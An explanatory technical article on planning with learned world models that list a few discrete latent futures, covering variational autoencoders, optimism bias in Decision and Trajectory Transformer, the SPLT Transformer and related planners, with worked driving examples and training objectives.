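# Planning with learned world models that list a small set of possible futures, and how well those futures cover what other agents do

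## What does it mean to plan by searching over futures that a model has learned?

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next in an environment, given what an agent does. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to an early control system by Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by its own network. Many authors now apply the term to general-purpose simulators, including video generators. In reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn to act to collect reward, the term still has a narrower meaning. It refers to a function that takes in the current state and an action, and outputs probabilities for the next state and a predicted reward.

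Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two ways to use such a model. The model can generate imaginary experience in advance, on which the agent trains a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. Or the agent can use the model at the moment of decision, which is called test-time search. It compares predicted futures, executes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again. Test-time search takes more computation per decision, but the agent can use the same model with any reward, including one that changes often.

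Other agents make the search harder because their intentions are hidden. One family of planners handles this by listing a small set of possible futures, each with its own discrete code, and testing every plan against all of them. Researchers have tried these planners mostly on driving, in simulators and on recorded traffic. A plan that does well in every listed future is reliable only to the extent that the list covers the behaviours other drivers can show.

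### Turning across an oncoming car

Suppose a car, called the ego, is planning a left turn across a lane of oncoming traffic. One other car is approaching, and it may go straight or turn off before it reaches the ego's path. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of situation as its motivating case, in which the same turn ends in a clean crossing or a crash depending on an intention that the ego cannot observe. Such a future is multimodal, meaning that it has several distinct likely outcomes rather than one outcome with some noise around it.

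To evaluate "turn now", the planner feeds the current state and the action into the world model, which outputs a next state and a reward. It then feeds that predicted state back in with the next action, and so on. The resulting chain is a rollout, and the number of steps it looks ahead is the horizon. The planner scores each rollout by its return, the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

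$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose each step of progress gives a reward of 1, a crash gives a reward of −100, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A crash three steps ahead then adds −100 × 0.9³, or about −73, to the rollout's return. Because a rollout stops at the horizon, planners often add the model's estimate of the return beyond it.

Four rollouts describe the decision. If the ego turns and the other car leaves its lane, the return is high. If the ego turns and the other car goes straight, they collide. If the ego waits, the return is modest whatever the other car does. A planner can fail because the model predicts a future that no car would follow, or because the search handles correct predictions badly.

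### Why squared error predicts the average

The usual way to train a network to predict a number is to penalise the square of its error. Say that two seconds from now the oncoming car will be 0 metres from the centre of its lane if it goes straight, and 8 metres from it if it turns off, and that each happens half the time. A model that must output one number m has an expected squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m-8)^2.$$

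The average squared error is smallest at m = 4, where it equals 16. Predicting either of the true outcomes, 0 or 8, gives 32. So training pushes the model towards predicting a car halfway out of its lane, which happens in neither future. More data does not help, because 4 is the prediction that minimizes squared error. A planner that relies on this prediction would time its turn against a car half out of the way, when the real one is either gone or about to cross the ego's path.

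The same thing happens in a probabilistic model that predicts a single bell curve. If the network outputs only the centre and the width is fixed, maximising the probability of the data is the same as minimising squared error. If the network also learns the width, the curve has a standard deviation of 4 metres but still peaks at 4 metres.

Villaflor and colleagues built a small driving test around this type of future. The ego car follows a lead car that half the time brakes hard to stop just before the 70-metre mark, and otherwise speeds up immediately to the maximum of 10 metres per second. The ego car can't tell beforehand which will happen. Averaging the two futures gives a lead car that continues at a middling speed. If the ego car planned on that average, it could hit the lead car when it brakes and would lag needlessly behind when it speeds up.

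The remedy is to give the model an extra input, z, with two possible values. It can then predict 0 metres for z = 1 and 8 metres for z = 2, and both predictions can be exactly right. Here z is a latent variable, meaning that its values are not in the data and have to be inferred during training. One value of a discrete latent variable, usually held fixed along a whole predicted future, is called a latent mode. A behaviour mode is a distinct kind of behaviour that drivers show, such as yielding or not yielding. In the lead-car test, the latent modes matched the behaviour modes, and the model with codes predicted both the braking and the speeding car.

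### The variational autoencoder

Training requires a way to decide which value of z goes with each example. The standard tool for this is the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It assumes that data arise in two steps. First, a code z is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the prior. Then a network called the decoder turns the code into a distribution over data. A separate network, the encoder, takes in a recorded example and outputs a probability for each code that could have produced it. The 2013 paper dealt with continuous codes, but planners that list futures use discrete ones, which need a different training method but keep the same structure.

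A model used for prediction must also take into account the scene so far. Kingma and Welling (2019) point out in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* that this requires little change, because the observed scene becomes another input. During training, the encoder compresses the whole recorded trajectory, including the future, into a code, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the future from the past and the code. When the planner has to decide, there is no recorded future to encode, so it drops the encoder and supplies the codes itself.

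Ideally, training would maximise the probability p(x) that the model gives to each recorded example x. With neural networks and continuous codes that quantity is too expensive to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here q is the encoder's output and p(z) is the prior. The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when the decoder can reproduce the example from the encoder's codes. The divergence term measures how much q differs from p(z). It is zero when the two are equal, and it penalizes each bit of information that passes through the code.

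The oncoming car shows how reconstruction and divergence trade off. Suppose the decoder is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, and the prior gives each of two codes a probability of one half. The scores here leave out a constant that is the same in every case. If the model ignores the code and predicts 4 metres, the reconstruction score is −½ × 16 = −8 and the divergence is 0, for a total of −8. If it uses one code for each future, the reconstruction score is 0 and the divergence is log 2, about 0.69, for a much better total of −0.69. But if the two futures are only one metre apart, averaging them lowers the total by 0.125, while separate codes still lower it by 0.69, so the best model leaves the code unused. A difference between futures can therefore matter a great deal to a driver and still be too small, in the units of the training loss, for the model to give them separate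 codes.

The divergence term also discourages the encoder from relying on codes that the prior almost never produces. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) derives that training with this term raises the likelihood of the data under codes from the prior, so the prior and decoder can generate realistic data without the encoder after training.

### Codes for a state and codes for a whole future

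World models use discrete latent variables for two quite different purposes, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

In most well-known systems, a code describes the state of the world at a single step. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, agents that learn by practising in imagined rollouts, work this way. According to Murphy, a recurrent network keeps a running summary of the past, and at every time step the model draws a new discrete latent variable to account for what the summary does not determine. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) also uses a code for each step but changes its form. Dreamer's codes are one-hot vectors, lists of zeros with a single one, so every code is equally far from every other. Scannell and colleagues instead round the encoder's output to a fixed grid, on which neighbouring codes can stand for similar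 states. Five levels on one channel and three on another give fifteen codes for each latent dimension. From the current code and an action, their network outputs a probability for every possible next code, as a classifier does for labels. The rollout samples one of these codes and continues from it.

Each step of this type of rollout adds a little uncertainty about the oncoming car. The car's intention shows up only in the accumulated draws, because the model has no separate variable for it. The number of possible rollouts multiplies with every step.

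A code can also represent an entire future. The planner then sets the code once, for example to the value that training has associated with another driver going straight, and keeps it fixed for every predicted step. The state still changes at each step, but the driver's predicted maneuver stays the same. Planners that list a small set of futures rely on codes of this type.

### Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer

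A planner that lists possible futures still needs a way to choose among them. Two influential methods from 2021 show what can go wrong. Both learn from a fixed log of past behaviour without new trials, which is called offline reinforcement learning. They model that log much as a language model models text, using the same type of network, the transformer.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) arranges each recorded run as a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go", the reward still to come. The network learns to predict the next action from what precedes it. At test time the user sets a desired return, the network outputs an action that typically preceded such a return in the recorded runs, and after each step the program reduces the target by the reward received. This approach can produce good behaviour from poor data. In one task, an agent must pick up a key in one room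 to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time after training on 10,000 runs of random actions.

Trajectory Transformer (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*) contains a world model. It converts each dimension of every state and action into a discrete token, adds the rewards, and learns to predict the whole sequence. To choose an action, it adapts beam search from language processing, extending several candidate sequences at once and keeping the few with the highest predicted reward so far plus predicted reward-to-go. The agent executes the first action of the best sequence and then searches again. Because the model samples actions and states together, the candidates stay close to behaviour in the logged data, which helps keep the search from exploiting errors in the model. But each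 sequence also includes what happens in the world, and the search selects this for high reward just as it selects the agent's actions.

### The five-state example

Villaflor and colleagues show the consequence in an example with five states. The agent starts in s₀, which gives no reward, and has two actions. Action 1 leads to s₁₁, with a reward of +10, or s₁₂, with a reward of −10. Action 2 leads to s₂₁, with a reward of +6, or s₂₂, with a reward of +4. The two outcomes of each action are equally likely, and the run then ends. The training log comes from an agent that chose its actions at random, so each of the four outcomes makes up a quarter of it.

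| | Possible returns | Average | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | +10 or −10 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Action 2 | +6 or +4 | 5 | +4 | +6 |

Action 2 is better on average and better in the worst case. Both methods nevertheless choose action 1.

If Trajectory Transformer has learned the environment perfectly, it predicts all four transitions, with returns of +10, +6, +4 and −10. The search keeps the sequence with the highest return, +10, and the agent executes its first action. The predictions are correct, but the search has chosen the transition to s₁₁ as though it were one of the agent's own moves.

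Decision Transformer needs a target, and the usual heuristic is the highest return in the log, here 10. The network has learned which actions preceded which returns, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(a_1 \mid R=10) = \frac{P(R=10 \mid a_1)\,P(a_1)}{P(R=10)} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.25} = 1.$$

Every run that earned 10 began with action 1. Action 1 earned −10 just as often, but conditioning on success excludes those runs. A lower target can fix this case, since asking for 6 produces action 2, but this requires knowing beforehand which return to ask for. A target of 5, the true average return of action 2, matches no run in the log.

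This is optimism bias: choosing an action because its best outcome is good, as if the environment were sure to produce that outcome. At the intersection, it means turning because the oncoming car leaves its lane in the best rollout. The bias also appeared in the lead-car test. Decision Transformer, given the highest return in the log as its target, crashed every time the lead car braked. Trajectory Transformer avoided crashes at its default settings but did little better than plain imitation of the log. With a more aggressive search, it sometimes crashed because it chose the rollout in which both cars continue at full speed.

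Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, reached the same diagnosis independently. In their gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average. Among the logged runs with a return of exactly 1, a third had gambled. An agent that imitates those runs therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. They also prove that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on that target leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. In the five-state example, conditioning on a return of 10 raises the chance that action 1 leads to s₁₁ from one half to one, so the condition fails.

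The proof also explains why the problem went unnoticed. In a deterministic environment, each action has one outcome, so a run that succeeded once will succeed again if repeated. Paster and colleagues note that the standard benchmarks, Atari games and simulated locomotion, are deterministic or nearly so. Chen and colleagues had themselves suggested conditioning on distributions of returns in random environments.

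The error is that the search maximises over actions and outcomes together, which gives a value of 10 and selects action 1. A sound planner maximises only over its own actions. It takes either the average over outcomes, which gives 5, or the minimum, which gives 4, and both select action 2. This requires a model that separates the agent's choices from the world's responses. Villaflor and colleagues built such a model, the SPLT Transformer, which uses one set of codes for the agent's behaviour and another for everything else.

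## How does fixing one code for the whole horizon keep the search small?

SPLT's planner tests each kind of ego behaviour against each way the surroundings might respond. The number of combinations it tests depends mainly on how often it can choose new codes.

Take 4 ego codes and 8 world codes, which make 32 pairs, and a horizon of 5 steps. If the planner may pick a new pair at every step, the possible futures form a tree. It has 32 branches after one step, 32 × 32 after two, and after five steps

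$$32^5 = 33{,}554{,}432$$

end points, or leaves. Filling in the whole tree takes about 34.6 million predictions. If the planner picks one pair at the start and keeps it, there are 32 rollouts of 5 steps each, and the model makes 160 predictions.

With C_π ego codes, C_w world codes and a horizon of H steps, a tree search that can choose new codes at every step has (C_π C_w)^H leaves. Fixing one pair of codes for the whole horizon reduces the search to C_π C_w H predictions, which grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. For example, with 32 code pairs and ten steps, the tree has about 10¹⁵ leaves, while the fixed-code search needs 320 predictions.

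A planner can also keep each pair for L steps and then choose again, which gives (C_π C_w)^(H/L) possible futures. With 32 pairs and a horizon of 15 steps, the numbers are:

| Steps before a new choice | Choices along one future | Possible futures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 5 | 33,554,432 |
| 5 | 3 | 32,768 |
| 15 | 1 | 32 |

In SPLT, Villaflor and colleagues build each code from at most four binary variables. This gives up to 16 ego codes and 16 world codes, so the planner needs at most 256 rollouts. A GPU can run all 256 in parallel, and decision time then grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

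Fixing the codes doesn't stop the search from growing with the number of agents. If each of N vehicles has its own code with K values, there are K^N combinations before counting the ego's codes. Ten vehicles with two intentions each give 1,024 combinations, and 4 ego codes raise that to 4,096 rollouts. SPLT avoids this growth by using one world code for all the surroundings, including traffic lights and cars that come into sensor range. But four vehicles with two independent intentions each would already need all 16 of that code's values. Multiple Futures Prediction, an earlier traffic model by Tang and Salakhutdinov that influenced SPLT, gives every vehicle its own fixed code.

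### What still changes during a rollout

Only the codes stay the same. SPLT has one decoder for the ego's actions and one for everything else, and they take turns:

$$\hat a = f_\pi(h, z^\pi)$$

$$(\hat s, \hat r) = f_w(h, \hat a, z^w)$$

The history h contains the recorded states and actions, followed by those the model has predicted so far. At each step, the ego's decoder takes h and the ego code z^π and outputs the next action â. The world decoder then takes h, â and the world code z^w and outputs the next state ŝ and the reward r̂.

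Suppose one ego code represents following closely. If the world code makes the lead car brake, the predicted gap shrinks and the ego's decoder outputs braking. If the world code makes the lead car speed up, the same ego code produces acceleration. An ego code therefore works as a rule for responding to whatever happens, and the search compares these driving styles rather than fixed sequences of pedal movements.

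The ego's first action depends only on the recorded past and the ego code, because no predicted state exists yet. All rollouts that share an ego code therefore begin with the same action and differ only afterwards. This matches the ego's real situation, where it must act before it sees the response, so its first action cannot depend on whether the other car will yield.

Both decoders output a single estimate at each step, with no random draw, so each pair of codes gives exactly one rollout. All the variety in the predictions comes from the codes, so if they leave out some behaviour, running the model again will not produce it.

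### What a fixed code leaves out

Suppose the ego plans to cross an oncoming lane three seconds from now. One world code predicts that an oncoming car will go straight and pass the crossing point after two seconds. Another predicts that it will stop to let the ego through. The plan is safe in both futures, but a driver who hesitates and then goes might reach the crossing point after three seconds, and neither code describes that behavior.

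The decoder can still produce a change of behaviour that follows from the predicted states, such as a car braking because the ego has pulled out in front of it. It can produce a change with a hidden cause only if training has given that sequence, such as "hesitates, then goes", its own code. Covering these sequences would take many codes. With 8 intentions and 5 steps, there are 8 futures in which the driver never changes intention, and 8 × 7 × 4 = 224 in which the driver changes exactly once.

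Fixing the ego code has another drawback when new information will arrive later. Suppose the ego can stay back at a junction or edge forward, and it can see whether the oncoming car is signalling only if it edges forward. The oncoming car's two possible intentions are equally likely.

| Ego plan | Return if the car turns off | Return if it goes straight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
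| Edge forward, then turn | 9 | −91 | −41 |
| Edge forward, then stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A search that fixes one of these plans for the whole horizon chooses to stay back. A tree search could edge forward, then turn or stop depending on the signal it observes. That earns 9 or 1, an average of 5, so edging forward is the better first action. The fixed-code search leaves out the value of being able to decide later, unless an ego code already stands for "edge forward and react to what you see". The decoder can represent that behavior if drivers in the training data often did it.

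Villaflor and colleagues have the planner search again after every action, 5 or 10 times a second in their driving tests, which lets it respond to many changes of intention. Once the hesitating car starts to move, the next search takes its speed into account, and the rollouts predict its arrival at about the right time. However, the ego still needs enough room to respond. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 8.3 metres to stop. If the other driver changes intention when the ego is 5 metres from the conflict point, a new search comes too late for it to stop before that point.

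Replanning does not help when the ego must act to get the information. At the junction, the planner stays back, gets no new information about the oncoming car, searches again and stays back again. Replanning works better when the information arrives without the ego acting. This often happens in traffic, because an approaching driver's intention eventually becomes clear wherever the ego is waiting.

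### Choosing a new code at every step

A planner can search a tree without expanding every branch. Monte Carlo tree search runs many simulations from the current state down the tree. At every branching point, it favours branches with a high estimated value and gives a bonus to likely branches that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new state, estimates its value with a network, and updates the averages along the path. The full tree grows exponentially with the horizon, and Villaflor and colleagues object that step-wise search of this kind does too. But the user sets the number of simulations, and for the same number, a longer horizon leaves more of the tree unexplored.

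*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) used this search with learned codes for the environment. An encoder maps a recorded sequence of states and actions to a vector, which the model replaces with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. The index of that entry is the code. It represents the part of the next state that the past and the agent's action do not determine. A second network then learns to predict codes, rewards and values, and the search alternates between branching over the agent's actions and the environment's codes.

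The idea was tested on chess, with the opponent treated as part of the environment. Chess is deterministic, but an agent that observes only its own moves cannot know what position will come next. The model was trained on about 3.5 million recorded games. Each code combined one entry from each of two 128-entry codebooks, which allows 16,384 values, and the planner ran 1,200 simulations per move.

The baseline was MuZero, a game-playing system that learns a model and searches it, but assumes that each action has only one outcome. MuZero played well against the chess program Stockfish when it could learn from and plan over both players' moves. With only its own moves, it played far worse, and more simulations made it weaker still, because its model did not account for the opponent's unseen choices. The planner with codes also had only its own moves, but it played as well as the two-player version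 of MuZero.

That result depended on how the search handled the opponent's branches. At each of them it picks the code k that maximises

$$\hat Q(s,k) + P(k \mid s)\,U(s,k)$$

where P is the learned probability of the code and U is larger for codes that the search has seldom tried. The user sets the first term. Setting it to −Q, the negative of the agent's value, makes the search look for the replies that hurt most. Setting it to 0 makes the search follow the learned probabilities, which approximates an average. Setting it to +Q assumes a cooperative environment, and that is the optimism bias again: in their conference slides, Villaflor and colleagues liken plain beam search to taking the maximum at these branches.

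The chess planner needed the −Q setting to match two-player MuZero. With the setting at 0, it played worse, and extra simulations did not seem to help. Ozair and colleagues attributed this to the training games, which came from players of widely differing strength, so the average reply was a poor predictor of Stockfish's moves.

They also measured how well the codes covered possible futures in a three-dimensional maze. The model generated 1,000 futures from each recorded start, and its score was the error of the future closest to the real one. A model that made a single prediction did much worse than every model with latent variables because it predicted the mean of the possible outcomes.

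*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, which extends MuZero to stochastic environments. In each step, the agent's action leads to an afterstate, such as the backgammon board after one player has moved and before the other has rolled the dice, and a chance code then leads to the next state. The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the search favours good actions, and chance nodes, where it draws a code according to its learned probability. Because it never selects a chance code for its value, the search cannot plan as if the agent could choose lucky outcomes.

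Backgammon lets us check learned codes against a known list of outcomes. Two dice can land in 21 distinct ways, and Stochastic MuZero learned a distribution over exactly 21 outcomes. In Go, where nothing is random, it learned only one. With a much smaller search, it outperformed the backgammon program GNUbg at its Grandmaster setting, which examines several million positions on average. In the puzzle game 2048, it beat earlier agents that had access to the game's exact rules for chance. The backgammon result is encouraging about coverage, but dice are a favourable case because every roll appears often in training, while rare behaviour by other drivers does not.

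Choosing a new code at every step suits backgammon because each roll is independent of the last. A code for the whole horizon would need a separate value for every sequence of rolls, and three rolls have 21³ = 9,261 possible sequences. Choosing a new code at every step also suits chess, where each reply can change the game and the program has seconds to compute a move. In traffic, a driver's intention usually lasts longer than one planning step, so most branches in a step-wise tree would describe small variations in speed and position, and the planner would use much of its computing time on them.

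### Codes that last for several steps

The middle rows of the table of possible futures are for planners that keep a code for a few steps. An early example is the Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*, trained it to compress every three steps of a recorded run into one of 512 codes. A 15-step horizon then takes 5 codes. That still allows 512⁵ sequences, about 3.5 × 10¹³, so TAP uses beam search. In its timing tests it kept 64 partial sequences and extended each with 4 sampled codes. It scores sequences by predicted return, with a heavy penalty for those that were improbable in the data.

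Trajectory Transformer takes longer to choose an action as the number of action dimensions grows, because it predicts each dimension separately. TAP's decision time hardly changes, and TAP was fast enough to control a real robot 20 times a second. The two methods scored about the same on simulated walking robots, 82.5 for TAP and 82.2 for Trajectory Transformer, but on a simulated robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom, TAP averaged 51.9 and Trajectory Transformer 20.1.

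However, a TAP code describes the agent's actions and their results together. Jiang and colleagues argue that the agent can carry out any sequence that is possible under their model, but the argument assumes a deterministic environment. In traffic, a code could represent "accelerate, and the gap opens". A planner that chose this code for its high return would be assuming that the gap will open, even though that depends on other drivers.

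*Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) introduces L-MAP, a planner that keeps the three-step codes but changes the search. For each candidate code, L-MAP samples several codes that could follow, treats them as possible outcomes, and averages over them in a Monte Carlo tree search. Its encoder also assigns codes without access to the return. Otherwise the same action could get one code when it happened to turn out well and another when it turned out badly, and the planner would favor the first. This optimism bias can enter while the codes are being learned, before any search.

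The tests used simulated hopping and walking robots pushed by random forces. Over 12 datasets, L-MAP averaged 68.63, compared with 52.53 for TAP and 46.28 for Trajectory Transformer. Without the random forces, L-MAP still led TAP by 79.73 to 70.77, so randomness in the environment does not explain the whole difference. Luo and colleagues suggest that averaging also helps because the recorded behaviour was random and because different situations can share a code. L-MAP executes only the first of the three actions before it searches again, so the robot is not committed to the other two.

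The forces in those tests changed from one step to the next. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem closer to a driver's hidden intention, in which each run has a hidden level of disturbance that stays the same until the run ends. Its planner, I-TAP, feeds recent history into the model, by default 6 codes covering 18 steps, so that the predictions reflect the level implied by that history. It does not try every possible level. I-TAP also replaces the single code with a short stack, in which the first code gives a rough approximation and each later code corrects the remaining error.

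On datasets that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, I-TAP averaged 98.50, against 93.04 for L-MAP and 75.26 for TAP, and it led by similar or larger margins on poorer data. Removing the search lowered the scores at every length of history. With a search two codes deep, a model that read 6 codes of history matched one that read 12, so a deeper search can partly replace a longer history. Longer histories also slowed each decision, from about 0.09 seconds with 1 code of history to 0.35 seconds with 12 in the deepest search.

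I-TAP's approach works better than listing every value of a fixed code when the hidden quantity can already be inferred from the past. When an oncoming driver has not yet slowed or signalled, the planner has very little to infer from and still has to consider both intentions. The multi-step planners in general suit tasks where a good plan has several distinct phases, or where actions have many dimensions and disturbances keep arriving.

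Codes can also cover much longer stretches. In *Value-Preserving Action Quantization*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) let each code stand for 16 steps of movement by an object that a robot is pushing. With 8 codes and a tree 5 levels deep, the search looks about 80 steps ahead over 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences. They also prove how much a planner can lose by working with a small set of codes:

$$\Delta \le B \times \frac{L_r + \gamma L_V}{1-\gamma}$$

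Here Δ is the largest difference, over all states, between the best return achievable with the full range of actions and the best achievable with the coded ones. B measures the worst mismatch between the next states that the two sets of actions can reach. L_r and L_V limit how quickly rewards and values can change from one state to another. If both equal 1 and γ is 0.9, the fraction is 19, so a mismatch of 0.1 can reduce the best achievable return by at most 1.9. The codes therefore need to reproduce the reachable next states, and reproducing the actions themselves may not achieve this.

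The experiments support this. In tests with obstacles that were absent from training, codes learned from object movements succeeded in 78%, 97% and 81% of trials on three shapes, while codes learned from actions succeeded in 47%, 59% and 58% with the same search. On a real robot, the planner completed all 30 trials after training on 10 minutes of demonstrations per object. However, the theorem compares two sets of actions within the same environment, so it applies to the ego's codes and gives no guarantee about codes for other agents. The search also picks a movement first and then looks up actions to produce it. That is reasonable for a block on a table, but another driver may not make the movement the planner has picked.

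### Sampling sequences of codes

When even a partial tree is too slow, a planner can sample a few code sequences and improve them. *Hydra* (Nazeri, Card and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot navigation system with 64 codes for the robot's positions and 64 for its motor commands. A plan is 12 codes long, so the position codes alone allow 64¹², or about 5 × 10²¹, sequences. The system starts from the model's guess of what an expert would do, adds noise to make 18 candidates, and converts them into codes. It scores them, uses the best to start the next round, and stops after three rounds. The score combines distance to the goal with several penalties, including ones for movements that were rare in the demonstrations and for predicted views that match no visual code well.

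Hydra planned in about 0.9 seconds and reached the goal in 10 of 10 trials in open space, 8 of 10 with an obstacle in the way and 8 of 10 around a blind corner. An earlier navigation model with the same search settings took more than 500 seconds per plan and never succeeded. Hydra was faster mostly because it didn't generate images, while the earlier model had to turn every candidate into pictures before scoring it. A planner with no codes that also skipped this step took about 0.7 seconds.

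The effect of the codes on success is harder to isolate. A version of Hydra without them succeeded in only 10% to 20% of trials, but it ran one round of search instead of three and could not use three of the penalties, which need codes to compute. The search also delays the robot's reactions. On a long route, the delay led it to miss a fork in a corridor, and it succeeded in 40% of trials when it planned for itself, compared with all of them when it followed waypoints.

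Sampled search suits a robot that must string together many short movements, such as a left turn, a straight stretch and a right turn around a corner. One fixed ego code could cover that sequence only if training had assigned a code to the whole sequence. Hydra has no separate code for what another agent intends. Nazeri and colleagues say a fixed-size codebook may not be expressive enough for moving agents.

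## How is such a model trained, and how does it choose an action?

Unlike Hydra, the SPLT (SeParated Latent Trajectory) Transformer has a code for what other agents may do, and how it learns that code determines which futures its planner can test. Villaflor and colleagues published the method in 2022 and tested it on simulated driving and simulated robots.

SPLT learns from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. It consists of two variational autoencoders, each with its own encoder, codes and decoder: a policy model, which learns how the ego acts, and a world model, which learns what happens around it. In the doctoral thesis that followed, *Offline Learning for Stochastic Multi-Agent Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Villaflor (2024) states that the ego codes should offer a good range of behaviours in any situation, and that the world codes should cover most of the ways in which other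 agents might respond. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the log but does not measure whether the codes meet either requirement, so coverage can only be a by-product of reconstruction.

### From a recorded window to a code

Training uses short windows cut from the log. A window lists states and actions in order:

$$\tau = (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, \ldots, s_{t+K}, a_{t+K})$$

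Each encoder is a transformer that takes in the whole window at once, so the end of the window can affect how it codes the beginning. If the lead car holds its speed for three steps and brakes at the fourth, the world encoder can give this window a different code from one in which the car never brakes, even though the first three steps are identical. The decoder then learns to associate that code with braking that has not started yet. The planner needs such a code while the lead car is still holding its speed.

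The encoder averages the transformer's outputs into one vector, and a small network turns that vector into a probability for each binary digit of the code. During training, the encoder samples each digit according to its probability.

The random draw makes training harder. A small change in a probability usually leaves the drawn digit as it was, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. SPLT gets round this with the straight-through estimator, which replaces the drawn digit z with

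$$\tilde z = z + p - \mathrm{sg}(p)$$

where p is the encoder's probability and sg marks a quantity that the algorithm treats as a constant when it computes slopes. The last two terms cancel, so the decoder receives exactly 0 or 1. The slope, however, passes through p as if the decoder had received the probability itself. If p was 0.7 and a lower input would have reduced the decoder's error, training lowers the 0.7. This estimate of the slope is biased, because the decoder never received 0.7, but it allows the encoder and decoder to train together.

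Neither encoder receives rewards or returns, a precaution L-MAP also takes against optimism bias. But the policy encoder does receive the states, including the lead car's later behavior. An ego code can therefore come to represent "accelerates because the lead car sped up", when the planner needs "follows closely, whatever the lead car does". Neither model's objective prevents this. If the planner pairs such a code with a braking lead car, the ego's decoder may keep accelerating until the rollout ends in a crash. The search would then reject the code, so the code would probably be wasted and the planner would have fewer driving styles to choose from.

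### Getting the decoders to use the code

Unlike Decision Transformer, the policy decoder takes no target return. The world decoder predicts the next state, the reward, and the discounted return from the next step onwards.

In training, both decoders predict each step from the recorded steps before it, not from their own earlier predictions. With this practice, called teacher forcing, a decoder gains little from using the code. Once the recorded lead car has begun to brake, the decoder can predict more braking from its falling speed. The code helps mainly at the step where the braking starts, and large decoders often learn to ignore it.

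SPLT makes the code harder for the network to ignore by adding it to every input to the decoder. A transformer represents each item in a sequence by a list of numbers, its embedding. SPLT converts the code into a list of the same length and adds it to the embedding of every state and action. If the code were a separate item in the sequence, the network could learn to ignore it.

Teacher forcing also means that the decoders never continue from their own predictions in training. They must do so in planning, where there is no recorded future, so an early error can grow along the rollout.

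The two decoders also use each other's predictions for the first time when the planner runs. In training, the policy decoder sees only recorded responses, and the world decoder sees only recorded actions. A world model trained on cautious drivers would have to extrapolate to predict what happens when the ego follows closely and the lead car brakes. For the lead-car test and the first of their two driving benchmarks, Villaflor and colleagues collected data with controllers of varying aggressiveness, some of which crashed. The crashes let the world model learn the penalty for crashing.

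### The two training bounds

Each model trains on its own lower bound. For the policy model it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z^\pi|\tau)}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(a_{t+k}\mid \tau'_k, z^\pi)\Big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z^\pi|\tau)\,\|\,p(z^\pi)\big)$$

and for the world model

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z^w|\tau)}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(s_{t+k+1}, r_{t+k}, R_{t+k+1}\mid \tau_k, z^w)\Big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z^w|\tau)\,\|\,p(z^w)\big)$$

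Here τ′ₖ is the window up to the state s_{t+k}, and τₖ also includes the action a_{t+k}. R is the discounted return from the given step onwards. As in any variational autoencoder, the objective balances a reconstruction term against a divergence term weighted by β.

Both decoders output the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, so the reconstruction term is minus half the squared error, plus a constant. Villaflor and colleagues first rescale every quantity by its mean and standard deviation in the log. An error of one standard deviation therefore lowers the term by 0.5, whether it is in the lead car's speed or the ego's lane position, and regardless of how much it matters for safety. Squared error also brings back the averaging problem within each code. If windows with and without braking share a code, the decoder predicts something in between.

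The prior gives every combination of digits the same probability. For one binary digit, the divergence from this prior is log 2 − H, where the entropy H measures how uncertain the encoder is about the digit. The divergence is 0 if the encoder gives both values 50%, 0.64 if it is 99% sure of one value, and 0.69 if it is certain. If it is certain about four digits, the total divergence is 2.77.

Villaflor found values of β between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective, which reduces that 2.77 to 0.028 at most. Suppose again that two equally likely futures differ by d standard deviations in a single predicted number. Predicting the average adds d²/8 to the loss, while giving each future its own code adds β log 2. With β = 1, separate codes lower the loss only if d is above 2.35. With β = 0.01 the threshold is 0.24, and with β = 0.0001 it is 0.024. If the gap to the lead car has a standard deviation of 10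 metres in the log, these thresholds are about 24 metres, 2.4 metres and 24 centimetres. A low β therefore lets the codes separate futures whose differences matter to a driver.

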